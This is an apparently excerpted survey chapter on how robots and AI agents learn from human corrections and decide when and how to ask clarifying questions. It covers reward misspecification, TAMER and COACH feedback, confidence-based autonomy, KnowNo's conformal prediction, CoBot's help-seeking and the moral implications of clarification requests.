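*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when the teacher's reason is not among the robot's features. Suppose the robot considers only its speed and its distance from the laptop, and someone pushes the mug down because it might break. If the push also moves the mug slightly away from the laptop, the update rule puts more weight on avoiding the laptop. The robot has learned something false and still doesn't know that height matters. Keeping track of its uncertainty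 about the weights wouldn't solve this, because the robot would only be comparing the explanations it already has, and they may all be wrong.

Their solution is to make the robot estimate how well it can explain the person's behaviour. In their model, the probability of a push u is proportional to

e^(−β C_θ(u))

where C_θ(u) is the cost of the result if the person's preferences are θ. The number β measures how closely people's actions fit the robot's explanations. At β = 0 the person seems to push at random, and a very large β means that every push is nearly perfect. Earlier methods usually fixed β in advance, whereas this robot estimates it along with θ.

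Suppose a push raises the cost by 2, compared with not pushing, under every explanation the robot has. The push is then 0.14 times as probable as no push if β = 1, and 0.82 times as probable if β = 0.1. Seeing the push therefore makes a low β more credible. When β is low, the push barely changes the robot's beliefs about θ, so the robot doesn't draw strong conclusions from behaviour it can't explain.

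This prevents some false learning, but the robot cannot identify the missing reason from a low β, and the mug is still too high. Somebody has to tell the robot about height or give it a way to represent height. The robot could at least ask when its confidence is low, as robots do under confidence-based autonomy. Bobu and colleagues also point out that the robot may find a tolerable but wrong explanation, and that this becomes more likely as the robot can represent more objectives. It would then need many varied corrections before it noticed that no single explanation covered them all.

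### What people mean by "no"

Praise and criticism carry less information than a demonstration or a push, but anyone can give them. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that lead to high reward, and a designer can let a person supply the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested whether people use reward in the way these algorithms assume. Participants played Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which they used positive and negative rewards to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake.

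People rewarded Sophie for what it had done, as the algorithm assumed, but also to guide its next action. They gave more positive than negative feedback. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) note in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* that this bias can keep a robot from reaching the best behaviour, and suspect that cute robots make the bias worse.

Thomaz and Breazeal (2007) concluded that negative feedback is about both what the robot did and what it should do next. A person who says "no" when the robot picks up the wrong bowl disapproves of the action and also wants the robot to put the bowl down. An ordinary reinforcement learner responds only to the disapproval, by lowering its estimate of the action's value. It keeps holding the bowl and may not face the same choice again for a long time, so it seems to the teacher to have ignored the feedback.

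About 200 people took part in follow-up studies with modified versions of the game. In one version, negative feedback made Sophie undo its last action where it could. According to a summary of the researchers' 2008 paper on the website CogSci Summaries, participants then felt less ignored, and Sophie learned faster. With the undo, negative feedback reverses the action immediately as well as influencing Sophie's choice the next time it comes up. Some actions can't be undone, such as cracking an egg.

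The teacher can also object before the robot acts. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes experiments with Nexi, a robot that lost a lot of time getting back to where it had been after each bad action. The researchers made Nexi show what it was about to do so that a trainer could disapprove in time. This works only if the robot's signal is clear and the trainer is watching for it.

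### The same "no" in TAMER and COACH

Nexi learned through TAMER, a method that treats feedback as a value to predict. The trainer's approval and disapproval become numbers, which *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* calls "human reward". The agent learns a function H(s, a), its prediction of the feedback it will get for action a in situation s, and normally picks the action with the highest prediction. In a simple version, after feedback h it updates the prediction like this:

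H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [h − H(s, a)]

COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats feedback as a comment on the agent's current behaviour. Positive feedback means "better than what you usually do here", and negative feedback means "worse". The agent has a policy π, which gives the probability of each action, and feedback f adjusts the policy's parameters θ directly:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

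The last term is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely. Feedback moves the parameters that way if it is positive and the opposite way if it is negative.

Suppose the window-cleaning robot can wipe in strokes or in circles. Under TAMER, it currently predicts +1 for strokes and −0.5 for circles, and α is 0.5. Under COACH, it chooses strokes 80% of the time, one parameter controls that preference, and α is 1. It makes a stroke, and the teacher responds:

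| Feedback on the stroke | TAMER's prediction for strokes | COACH's probability of strokes |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | +1 | 80% |
| "No" (−1) | Falls to 0 | Falls to 77% |
| "Fairly good" (+0.5) | Falls to 0.75 | Rises to 82% |

After one "no", the TAMER robot still prefers strokes, because their value of 0 is higher than the other option's −0.5. A second "no" makes the two options equal. The COACH robot becomes slightly less likely to make strokes with each "no". Neither robot stops wiping, because "no" isn't an order to stop in either formula.

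TAMER and COACH differ more clearly in how they treat the mild praise. In TAMER, it lowers the value the robot assigns to strokes, because it was less than the robot had predicted. In COACH, any praise makes the robot more likely to repeat the stroke. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's feedback on an action depends on how the learner has been behaving, which favours the COACH reading. A teacher who warmly praised the first clumsy strokes may say little about the fiftieth good one, even though their opinion of strokes hasn't changed.

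### Training on many people's preferences

In 2025 and 2026, developers of foundation models also train them on human judgements. They commonly show people two outputs for the same request and ask which is better. The developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and adjust the main model so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model. They often add judgements from other AI models and tasks whose answers a computer can check.

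Choosing between two outputs is like pushing a robot arm, which in effect shows that the person prefers one path to another. Both can leave the reason for the preference unclear. If a rater prefers a longer answer because it is more accurate, the reward model may learn to reward length. Comparisons do avoid the problem of raters who praise everything, because each rater has to pick one output.

The reward model is usually a large neural network, so it is much less likely than the robot with the mug to lack a way to represent the rater's reason. But Bobu and colleagues' warning about expressive models still applies fully. A network that can fit almost any pattern of choices can fit the raters' choices for the wrong reasons, so a good fit is only weak evidence that it has learned what the raters cared about.

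A correction also takes much longer to affect the model itself. Nicolescu's teacher could delete a step with one word and see the result on the next run. A foundation-model agent can take a user's correction into account for the rest of the session, but its weights normally stay the same. The correction can change them only if the developer collects it and uses it in a later round of training, along with judgements from many other people, some of whom wanted the opposite. This is reasonable for a system with millions of users, since one person's "no" shouldn't change everyone's agent. But the person who gave the correction has no direct way to check whether the weights now reflect it, or whether the same round of training has disturbed something that already worked, as the lesson about the lid disturbed the pouring.

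## How an agent notices that it does not know what is wanted

An agent that asks questions only when its instructions leave a task open has to detect when they do. Designers have built several kinds of trigger for a clarification request, which is a question to the teacher about what an instruction means or what to do next. The simplest kind has the agent ask about everything, so it needs no detection.

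### Asking about every step

A learning apprentice is a program that helps an expert with real work and learns from the expert's decisions. *LEAP* (Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg, 1985) describes one for designing computer chips, and *DISCIPLE-1* (Kodratoff and Tecuci, 1987) describes one for planning the manufacture of loudspeakers. Both programs asked the user to confirm or change each step of their reasoning.

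DISCIPLE deliberately over-generalised from an example, made up similar cases, and questioned the user to fill gaps in its knowledge. Kodratoff and Tecuci argued that over-generalising is harmless, and even necessary, when a user is there to answer.

As Huffman and Laird point out, the drawback is that the teacher has to examine every step. A teacher who has just approved fifty correct steps will probably only glance at the fifty-first. Approval prompts in today's agents carry the same risk.

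### Asking when stuck

Instructo-Soar asked only when it got stuck at an impasse, so its requests became rarer as it learned.

Huffman and Laird cite a study of human tutoring in which teachers took the initiative more often early on. Students took it more often as they learned, then less often once they had mastered the task. Instructo-Soar had to start every exchange, even at the beginning, when a learner knows least about what to ask.

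An impasse reveals missing or conflicting knowledge, but not false knowledge. Huffman and Laird give the mild example of an agent that never reaches an impasse because it does a task correctly, though inefficiently. A false rule is worse, as with Instructo-Soar's rule for picking up blocks, which was too broad because it ignored their size. An agent with that rule would reach for a block too big for its hand without asking, because the rule already determines its action.

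### Asking when a phrase has no match, or several

Rosie also checks whether it can connect each phrase of an instruction to something it knows. *Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Cognitive Agents* (Mohan, Mininger and Laird, 2016) explains how this works for the instruction "move the large red cylinder to the right of the blue triangle".

Rosie looks up the descriptive words in memory, finds the colours, sizes and shapes it has learned to associate with them, and lists the objects in view that match each description. It also looks up the spatial relation for "right of" and the task for "move". If it finds nothing for a word, it asks the teacher for an example.

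Rosie then combines the matches into possible actions and discards those it can't currently carry out. If one action remains, Rosie performs it. If several remain, the number of matches for each phrase shows which phrase is ambiguous, so Rosie can ask only about the cylinder and not the triangle. If none remains, it asks the teacher to take it through an example of the task. SHRDLU used the same kind of check when it did not guess which pyramid the user meant, but Rosie can also learn from the teacher's answer.

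The check fails when Rosie finds exactly one match and it is the wrong one. If the teacher wants a red cylinder that is out of the camera's view, and another one is on the table, Rosie will move the one on the table. Discarding impossible actions can cause a similar mistake. If the teacher says "Open it" about a pantry that is already open, and the stove is closed, opening the stove may be the only possible action left.

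A later agent called AILEEN uses the same method of comprehension in a simulated world, where ambiguities and failed searches also prompt it to interact and learn. In *Characterizing an Analogical Concept Memory for Architectures Implementing the Common Model*, Mohan, Klenk and colleagues (2020) report that AILEEN misidentified shapes and colours less than 0.1% of the time. Poor vision would therefore rarely cause wrong matches in that world, but it has only four shapes and five colours, and a real kitchen has more.

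### Asking when confidence is low

Many learning programs can estimate how likely their choice is to be right. Chernova and Veloso (2014), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, a paper that first appeared in 2009, describe an agent that uses such estimates to decide when to ask. It learns from demonstrations which action to take in each situation. Before it acts, it applies two tests:

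- **Is the situation familiar?** The agent asks for a demonstration if the nearest situation it has seen demonstrated is too far away. The limit is three times the average distance between a demonstration and its nearest neighbour.
- **Is the choice of action clear?** The agent also asks if its confidence in the action does not exceed a threshold.

The agent needs both tests because its confidence can be highest where it has the least information. If the demonstrations form a ring around an empty region, many programs assign their highest confidence to the middle of the ring, far from anything the teacher has shown them.

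To set the confidence threshold, the agent tests itself on held-back demonstrations and averages its confidence in the answers it got wrong. Suppose it wrongly chose "left" three times, with confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The threshold for "left" is then 0.6, so the agent would ask in the first two cases and make the third mistake without asking. Chernova and Veloso used the average so that noisy demonstrations would not distort the threshold. They suggest using the highest of these confidences for a more cautious agent.

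Either way, the agent will sometimes be confident and wrong. The second half of the method therefore lets the teacher correct any action the agent chose itself, without waiting to be asked. The teacher demonstrates what the agent should have done, and the agent links this to the situation in which it made the decision. For example, if a car is now too close to the one in front, the agent learns that it should have changed lanes earlier.

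Chernova and Veloso tested the method in a driving simulator. The agent's car travelled at a fixed 60 mph among slower cars, and could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. They compared five ways of choosing demonstrations, all of which began with the same 300:

| Who chose the demonstrations | Total needed | Time spent touching other cars after training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, guessing what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
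| Agent, with one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Agent, with several automatic thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, only correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Agent and teacher, combining requests and corrections | 703 | 0% |

The agent was better than the teacher at choosing useful demonstrations. But when it learned only from demonstrations it requested, it stopped asking while it was still hitting cars, usually by merging too close to them. Only the two methods that included corrections from the teacher eliminated collisions. In the combined method, the agent's requests produced 83% of all the demonstrations, but corrections made up 73% of the last 100 because the agent was by then rarely uncertain enough to ask.

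Corrections alone took fewer demonstrations than the combined method, but the agent had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 for the combined method. The teacher also had to watch constantly, and the researchers slowed the simulator from five frames a second to two so that the corrections would be accurate. The agent's requests were easier to handle because the simulator paused for them, which a real car at 60 mph could not do. The only teacher was one of the researchers, so the numbers might differ with other teachers.

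### Conformal prediction in KnowNo

Chernova and Veloso's threshold gives no guarantee about how often the agent will be wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, which uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to provide such a guarantee for robots that plan with a large language model.

The language model suggests four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and prompts the model to choose the letter of the correct one. The probability the model assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. These probabilities may be badly wrong, so before the robot starts work, the researchers measure how wrong they tend to be.

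For this calibration step, they collect 400 example situations and label the correct option in each. Each situation gets a score:

score = 1 − (probability the model gave to the correct option)

They then sort the scores from lowest to highest. If the robot should succeed in at least 85% of cases, the cut-off is the score at position 341 (401 × 0.85, rounded up). If that score is 0.8, the model gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.2 in about 85% of the calibration cases. From then on, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2, and these options are its prediction set.

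If a new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the prediction set will contain the correct option at least 85% of the time. Ren and colleagues calibrate slightly more strictly to be 99% sure that the guarantee holds for the particular 400 cases they collected.

Suppose someone says "Place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. They mean the plastic one, but the model leans the wrong way:

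| Option | Probability | In the prediction set? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.60 | Yes |
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.25 | Yes |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.07 | No |
| Put the metal bowl next to the microwave | 0.03 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | No |

The robot asks a question whenever more than one option remains, so here it asks which bowl the person means. A robot that took the most probable option would have microwaved the metal bowl. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the model would likely have given that bowl nearly all the probability, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

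In a real office kitchen, a robot that never asked for help chose a correct plan in 62% of trials. KnowNo raised this to 87%, against a target of 85%, but it asked for help in 67% of trials. A simpler method, which added up the model's raw probabilities until they passed a threshold, asked for help in 81% of trials to do equally well. In a food-sorting task with a target of 75%, KnowNo planned correctly in 76% of trials but asked for help at least once in 92%. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so an ordinary user would probably get fewer questions.

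The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's quality, because an agent with a worse model asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two letters. It still met the target but needed help in 86% of cases.

The guarantee also requires that new cases resemble the calibration cases, that the text given to the model describe the objects correctly, that the person answer truthfully, and that the robot be able to carry out the plan. The robot did not always meet the last condition in the kitchen, where it planned 87% of the tasks correctly but completed only 76%.

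The success rate is also an average over all cases. Suppose a tenth of a household's requests concern medicines, and the robot confidently misunderstands every one of them. It could still meet a 90% target if it handled every other request correctly.

### What has followed KnowNo

Later researchers have kept KnowNo's basic scheme but tried to relax its conditions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) further trains the language model that does the planning. For multi-step tasks, it bases the threshold on the planner's worst step in each calibration case, as KnowNo does.

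In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) drop the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. Their robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and describes it in words. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then judges which results fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as one of its options. If the resulting prediction set contains a single movement, the robot performs it. If the set contains several options, the robot asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and show it what to do.

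In one example, a user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements use the right-hand hole. When Yuan and colleagues asked the model directly, it strongly favoured that hole and ignored the possibility that the user was left-handed. They therefore make it list the possible intentions first, and then combine its judgements:

P(option) = Σ P(option | intention) × P(intention)

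Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to the user being right-handed. The right-hand hole gets about 0.7, and "none of the above" gets about 0.3 because none of the movements would suit a left-handed user. If the cut-off is 0.2, both options remain, so the robot asks.

In tests with a real robot arm, this raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over an earlier system that did not calibrate its judgements, but that is only three more successes in 20 trials. Simply telling the model to reason step by step worked badly, because it then judged almost everything ambiguous and asked nearly every time.

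Robots that turn images and instructions directly into motor commands have no list of options to choose from. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small network to use the pattern of uncertainty within each command to predict whether such a robot needed help. On familiar tasks, the network judged 89% of steps correctly. Conformal thresholds based on a single uncertainty score judged only 46% to 50% correctly, and about two-thirds of their requests for help were unnecessary. All the methods got worse when the objects or their positions changed. An expert had labelled a step as needing help if it made no progress on the task, so the network learned to predict failures in general, not specifically misunderstandings.

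The requirement that new cases resemble the calibration cases is easier to break than it seems. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and trained models the same and changed only how the models ran. They varied the numerical precision, which companies often reduce to save memory, and the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answers.

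On one multiple-choice benchmark with a target of 90%, the prediction sets contained the correct answer 90% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings didn't match, that fell to 64% on average and 51% for the worst mismatch. The drop was much smaller for other combinations of model and benchmark, and some prediction sets rose above the target.

KnowNo also turns planning into multiple-choice questions, so the same thing could happen to a robot. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the microwave example, the metal bowl would rise from 0.60 to about 0.84, and the plastic bowl would fall from 0.25 to about 0.15, below the cut-off. The robot would then put the metal bowl in the microwave without asking, although the kitchen, the instruction and the model were all the same.

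A developer can calibrate the robot under every setting it might use and keep the most cautious threshold, but the robot will then ask more often. Changes in the surroundings are harder to list in advance. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a robust form of conformal prediction that adds a safety margin to the threshold. Its guarantee covers changes up to a size that someone has to choose, and the actual change may be larger.

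### Mistakes that raise no doubt

Suppose a robot has washed hundreds of bowls in the dishwasher, and its owner asks it to clean the bowl on the table. The bowl is hand-painted and the dishwasher will ruin it, but the robot has no concept of a bowl that needs washing by hand. It knows how to use the dishwasher, so it reaches no impasse, and only one bowl matches the request. The situation looks like the earlier ones, and the robot's confidence is high. A planner like KnowNo includes the option "not listed here", but little in this situation would make the planner assign that option a high probability.

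Today's language models know about hand-painted bowls, but they will lack other facts, for example that this particular bowl belonged to the owner's grandmother and nobody is supposed to use it. Every trigger an agent applies to itself depends on what the agent can represent, so the agent will always miss some mistakes.

If the robot asked about every step, the owner could catch the mistake by seeing "put the bowl in the dishwasher" before the robot did it. But few owners would put up with that for every bowl. The owner could instead step in without being asked, as Chernova and Veloso's teacher could. That works only if the owner notices in time and the robot accepts an instruction it did not request.

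## Deciding whether to ask, and what to ask

An agent that is unsure what its teacher wants doesn't always need to ask. Questions take time and attention, and some doubts make little difference to the outcome. Chai and colleagues describe a robot learner that chooses, at each step, between actions on the task and communicative actions such as asking for confirmation. Asking a question is then one more action with benefits and drawbacks, and elementary decision theory gives a rule for when to do it.

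### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an instruction has two possible readings, and the agent gives the likelier one a probability of p. Acting on the right reading gains g, acting on the wrong one loses l, and asking costs c, which covers the delay and the interruption. An agent that acts on the likelier reading can expect, on average,

pg − (1 − p)l

If it asks and the teacher's answer settles the matter, it gets g − c. Asking is therefore better when

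(1 − p)(g + l) > c

The left side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by its full cost, which is the loss plus the gain the agent missed.

Suppose someone tells an office agent to get rid of "the old reports folder". Two folders fit, and the agent is 97% sure which one the person means. Let g be 10 and c be 1. If the agent only moves the folder to a recycle bin, a mistake is easy to reverse, so let l be 10. The left side is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, which is less than 1, so the agent should go ahead. If it deletes the folder permanently, a mistake can't be reversed, so l might be 100. The left side is then 0.03 × 110 = 3.3, so the agent should ask, even though it is just as confident as before.

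The agent should therefore act without asking only if p is at least 1 − c/(g + l). This threshold is 95% when l is 10, 99.1% when it is 100, and 99.9% when it is 1,000. Chernova and Veloso's driving agent and KnowNo both set their thresholds by how often the agent is wrong, without accounting for how much harm a particular mistake would do. An agent can also reduce l instead of asking, for example by moving the folder to the bin, saying so, and deleting it a month later.

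The agent has to estimate these numbers itself, and it may get them wrong. One that doesn't know the hand-painted bowl belonged to the owner's grandmother will set l at the price of a bowl. The rule also assumes that the teacher answers correctly. If the answer is right with probability q, asking is better when

(q − p)(g + l) > c

When deletion is permanent, asking about the folder is worthwhile only if the teacher answers correctly more than about 97.9% of the time, so even an important question can be useless if the teacher is careless.

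### Doubts that don't change the next move

CoBot, a wheeled robot at Carnegie Mellon University, had no arms and sometimes lost track of where it was. It escorted visitors to meetings and asked them for help on the way (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010, *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*). A visitor could click on a map to show CoBot its position.

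CoBot estimated its position from WiFi signals and kept many guesses at once. It had two signs of trouble, which were guesses that were widely spread and guesses that called for different next moves, such as turning at a junction and driving straight on. The researchers sent it around a schedule of 12 meetings, about 818 metres in all, under different rules for asking. When either sign was enough to prompt a question, it asked 62 questions and took 2,015 seconds. When it needed both, it asked eight and took 1,653 seconds. Without any questions it took 1,692 seconds, so asking eight saved 39 seconds and asking 62 added 323.

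Under the stricter rule, CoBot never asked in a corridor. Rosenthal and colleagues say this is because the next move in a corridor is always to carry on, wherever exactly the robot is. This fits the decision rule, since a wrong guess does no harm if every guess leads to the same action. But it can't be the whole explanation, because CoBot stopped to ask in corridors ten times under a third rule, which had it ask whenever its guesses called for different moves.

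### Three kinds of question

Once an agent has decided to ask, it still has to choose a question. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compares three kinds. With a label query, the robot performs the task and asks whether it did so correctly. With a demonstration query, it sets up a situation and asks the teacher to show it what to do from there. With a feature query, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether the height of a bottle matters.

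In a study of what people ask when learning, 12 participants learned four tasks from videos, such as stacking coloured shapes like a sandwich. Each participant asked roughly 41 questions in 25 minutes. Feature queries made up 82% of the questions, label queries 14% and demonstration queries 4%. Most were yes/no questions, and people often held up an object or acted out a movement as they asked.

In a second experiment, 18 people taught three pouring skills to Simon, a humanoid robot. Simon asked two scripted questions about each skill:

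| Kind of question | Example | Time to ask | Time to answer | People who ranked it smartest | People who ranked it easiest to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 14 seconds | 3 seconds | 3 | 10 |
| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 7 seconds | 24 seconds | 2 | 3 |
| Feature | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 10 seconds | 7 seconds | 13 | 5 |

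The differences in ease were not statistically significant. Simon also asked each kind of question about only one skill, so some of the differences may come from the skills rather than the kinds of question. Still, the strong preference for feature queries makes sense. A "no" to a label query doesn't identify which part of the movement was wrong, and the robot may already have spilled cereal by performing it. A feature query can directly settle a question that a series of demonstrations leaves open. The window-cleaning robot, for example, could have asked "Do I always make four strokes?"

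Feature queries are the hardest to generate, because the robot has to find an aspect of the task that is meaningful to the teacher. This was easier for the robot Simon, which could tilt the bottle to show what it was asking about instead of describing angles.

Yes/no questions have a weakness too, because they leave no room for conditions. One participant wrote afterwards, "I said yes, but that would only work for a full box of cereal", but the robot had received only the "yes". Cakmak and Thomaz suggest building robots that can understand "sometimes".

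In their first experiment, they told participants not to ask what a task was for, because explaining purposes to a robot would be impossible. That was reasonable in 2012, but a foundation-model agent can use the answer. "What is this for?" may be more useful than any of the questions above, and asking it might have preserved the rinsing step that Rosie would drop.

### Choosing the question that removes the most doubt

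An agent with several possible questions can compare how much each would reduce its uncertainty. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy H is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 when it is evenly divided between two possibilities. Deits and colleagues (2013) used this measure for a robot that followed instructions to handle objects. The robot chose the question it expected would most reduce the entropy over what the words referred to.

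Suppose someone asks for "the jar", and the agent gives four jars probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is about 1.85 bits. Asking "Do you mean this one?" about the likeliest jar would reduce it by 0.97 bits on average. If the likeliest and least likely jars are on the counter and the other two are on a shelf, asking "Is it on the counter?" would reduce it by 1 bit, because the two answers are equally likely. The second question is slightly better by this measure, although it never identifies a jar by itself.

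Entropy measures an agent's uncertainty without accounting for the consequences of a mistake. Suppose a person says "Pour that into a glass". There are two identical glasses, and the agent is 97% sure that "that" means the water and not the drain cleaner. Asking which glass would reduce the entropy by 1 bit, while asking about the bottle would reduce it by only about 0.19. A robot that chose questions by entropy would ask about the glass. Deits and colleagues also didn't have their robot decide whether to ask at all, since its questions directly followed the command. Besides entropy, an agent needs the decision rule to identify which doubts matter before it chooses between questions.

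### Wording a request so that a bystander understands it

Even a well-chosen question fails if the person can't tell what it refers to. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) describes robots that assembled IKEA tables and asked a nearby person for help when something went wrong, such as when a robot couldn't reach the one particular table leg it needed.

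Their method is called inverse semantics because it runs a model of language understanding backwards. Normally the model takes a sentence and finds the action that fits it. Here the robot starts with the action it wants, generates many sentences, and estimates how a listener would interpret each one. In simplified form, the score is

score = fit with the wanted action ÷ total fit with all possible actions

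Suppose there are three white legs in the room. "Give me the white leg" fits each equally well, say at 0.9, so it scores 0.9 ÷ 2.7, or about 0.33. "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" might fit the wanted leg at 0.8 and the others at 0.1 each, so it scores 0.8 ÷ 1.0, or 0.8. A robot that considered only the fit with the wanted action would choose the shorter sentence, because 0.9 is higher than 0.8, and the listener would have to guess which leg it meant.

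In an online test, people read a request, looked at a picture of the scene, and chose which of five videos showed what the robot wanted. According to the version of the paper submitted for review, they chose correctly 21% of the time for "Help me", which is no better than chance. Accuracy was 47% for fixed templates such as "Please hand me part 2", 52% for sentences chosen only for their fit, 64% for inverse semantics, and 94% for requests written by the researchers. Many of the remaining mistakes involved prepositions, as when people confused a leg "near" the table with one "under" it.

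Sixteen people then worked alongside the real robots while doing their own assembly task. When the robots used inverse semantics, people gave help without errors 78% of the time, compared with 57% when the robots said only "Please help me". They also satisfied more requests within a minute (80% versus 70%), but that difference was not statistically significant. Some participants responded with questions, which the robots couldn't understand.

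Today's language models write far more fluently than the small grammar in this study allowed, so the gap between 64% and 94% is probably easier to close now. But an agent can write fluently without considering what the other person can see. A user who returns to an agent after an hour and finds "Should I use the second option?" is in much the same position as the person who hears "Help me".

### Whom to interrupt

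CoBot could not press lift buttons, so it needed a person whenever it changed floors. It could wait at the lift for someone to come by, or go and fetch someone from an office. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, surveyed 50 people about what the robot should do. Most said it should try the lift first. Whether respondents expected a person to help depended significantly on how often and how recently the robot had already asked that person. If they left their office and found somebody already at the lift, 47% said they would be willing to help again within eight hours, compared with 69% if nobody was there.

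The researchers turned these answers into a cost for each office. It includes the distance, the interruption, the chance that the person is in and willing, and the chance that the trip turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose the occupant of an office 20 seconds away is 40% likely to agree, having helped twice this week, and someone 50 seconds away is 90% likely to. Count a refusal as 200 seconds lost, and leave out the other terms:

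- The nearer office costs 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 200 = 148 seconds.
- The farther one costs 50 + 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 200 = 115 seconds.

CoBot should go to the farther office.

CoBot also has to decide how long to wait at the lift before it leaves to fetch someone. The researchers used a solution to a puzzle about skiers who don't know how often they will ski. Such a skier should rent skis until the rent adds up to the purchase price, and then buy. If fetching someone takes three minutes, CoBot waits three minutes and then goes, so it never takes more than twice as long as it would have by going at once.

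In simulation, waiting at the lift before looking for help in the offices halved the number of office visits on a floor where someone came to the lift every five minutes, compared with going straight to the offices. On a floor where people came every ten minutes, it cut office visits by a fifth. In the real building, CoBot completed its first 66 trips just by waiting at the lift, for only about a minute on average, because people were curious and followed it around. Once the novelty had worn off, it waited about 190 seconds on average before it went to look for help. Novelty is likely to make any test of a new agent overstate people's patience with its questions.

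### Teachers who tire of questions

If an agent asks too often, its teacher may get irritated and start approving whatever it suggests. There is good evidence for the irritation. When five visitors tried CoBot, four thought it asked too many questions, and one of them would use it again only if it asked fewer. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, by Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, starts from the trade-off that a robot that asks too much annoys people, while one that asks too little may not finish its work. Cakmak and Thomaz also saw teachers ignore questions they judged to be bad.

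None of these studies measured whether tired teachers approve without reading. If they do, asking produces a net loss of c under the decision rule, because a teacher who always approves the agent's preferred interpretation is right exactly as often as the agent, making q equal to p. Asking may also do harm in practice, because the agent or its developer may treat the approval as confirmation.

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) found that people preferred teaching a robot that asked questions, and considered it more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach. But those people had come to teach a robot. Someone who has given an agent a job so they can do something else will probably have less patience for questions.

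An agent can respond by treating the teacher's attention as limited. In the folder example, asking about a 3% doubt over permanent deletion was worth 3.3. If a morning of trivial questions has raised the penalty for the next one from 1 to 4, an agent following the rule will delete the folder without asking. The agent should therefore account for how each small question affects later ones, and save its questions for actions that are hard to reverse. Asking "Which folder, 2019 or 2021?" instead of "Shall I delete the 2019 folder?" may also help, because the teacher can't answer the first question with a reflexive yes.

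### What a question implies

An agent that asks about the details of a command can seem willing to carry it out. Suppose someone tells a robot to knock over "the statue", and the robot knows of two. Dialogue systems have commonly asked for clarification as soon as they detected an ambiguity, before any other part of the system checked whether the action was acceptable. A robot with such a system would ask "Which one?" even if it would have refused to knock over either. Jackson and Williams (2022) argue that robots can in this way appear willing to carry out immoral commands when they are not.

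In their early experiments, participants read a conversation of this kind about damaging property. Afterward, they thought the robot would do the damage, and they judged the damage more permissible than they had before. In a preliminary analysis, the data were more than 1,000 times as probable if each effect was real as if it was not. This is strong evidence that the effects exist, but it doesn't show how large they are or whether they last beyond the experiment. The researchers later found the same pattern when people observed actual robots.

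The remedy proposed in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) changes the order of the checks. The robot first works out every possible reading of the command, then judges whether each one is permissible, and then decides how to reply. A robot that is not permitted to damage either statue can say so without asking which one was meant. The researchers built this into DIARC, the architecture from Tufts, because they knew of no other that could both reason about morality and generate clarification requests. A further experiment with human participants indicated that the new approach reduced both problems.

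An agent needs to take more care when only some readings of an instruction are permissible. If one statue is a museum piece and the other is a broken cast due to be thrown away, a robot could rule out the museum piece and smash the cast without asking. But the person may not have meant the cast. It would be safer for the robot to say that it won't touch the museum piece and ask whether the person wants the cast broken. An office agent faces the same choice when someone tells it to "delete the customer records" and there are two sets. If it just asks "Which ones?", it implies that the deletion should go ahead, and a user who was unsure may take the question as a sign that deleting them is fine.

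## How often foundation-model agents ask

Rosie and KnowNo have built-in triggers for asking questions, but most foundation-model agents don't. In 2026 several groups measured how often these agents ask when they should and when they don't need to.

### Recognising ambiguity and asking about it

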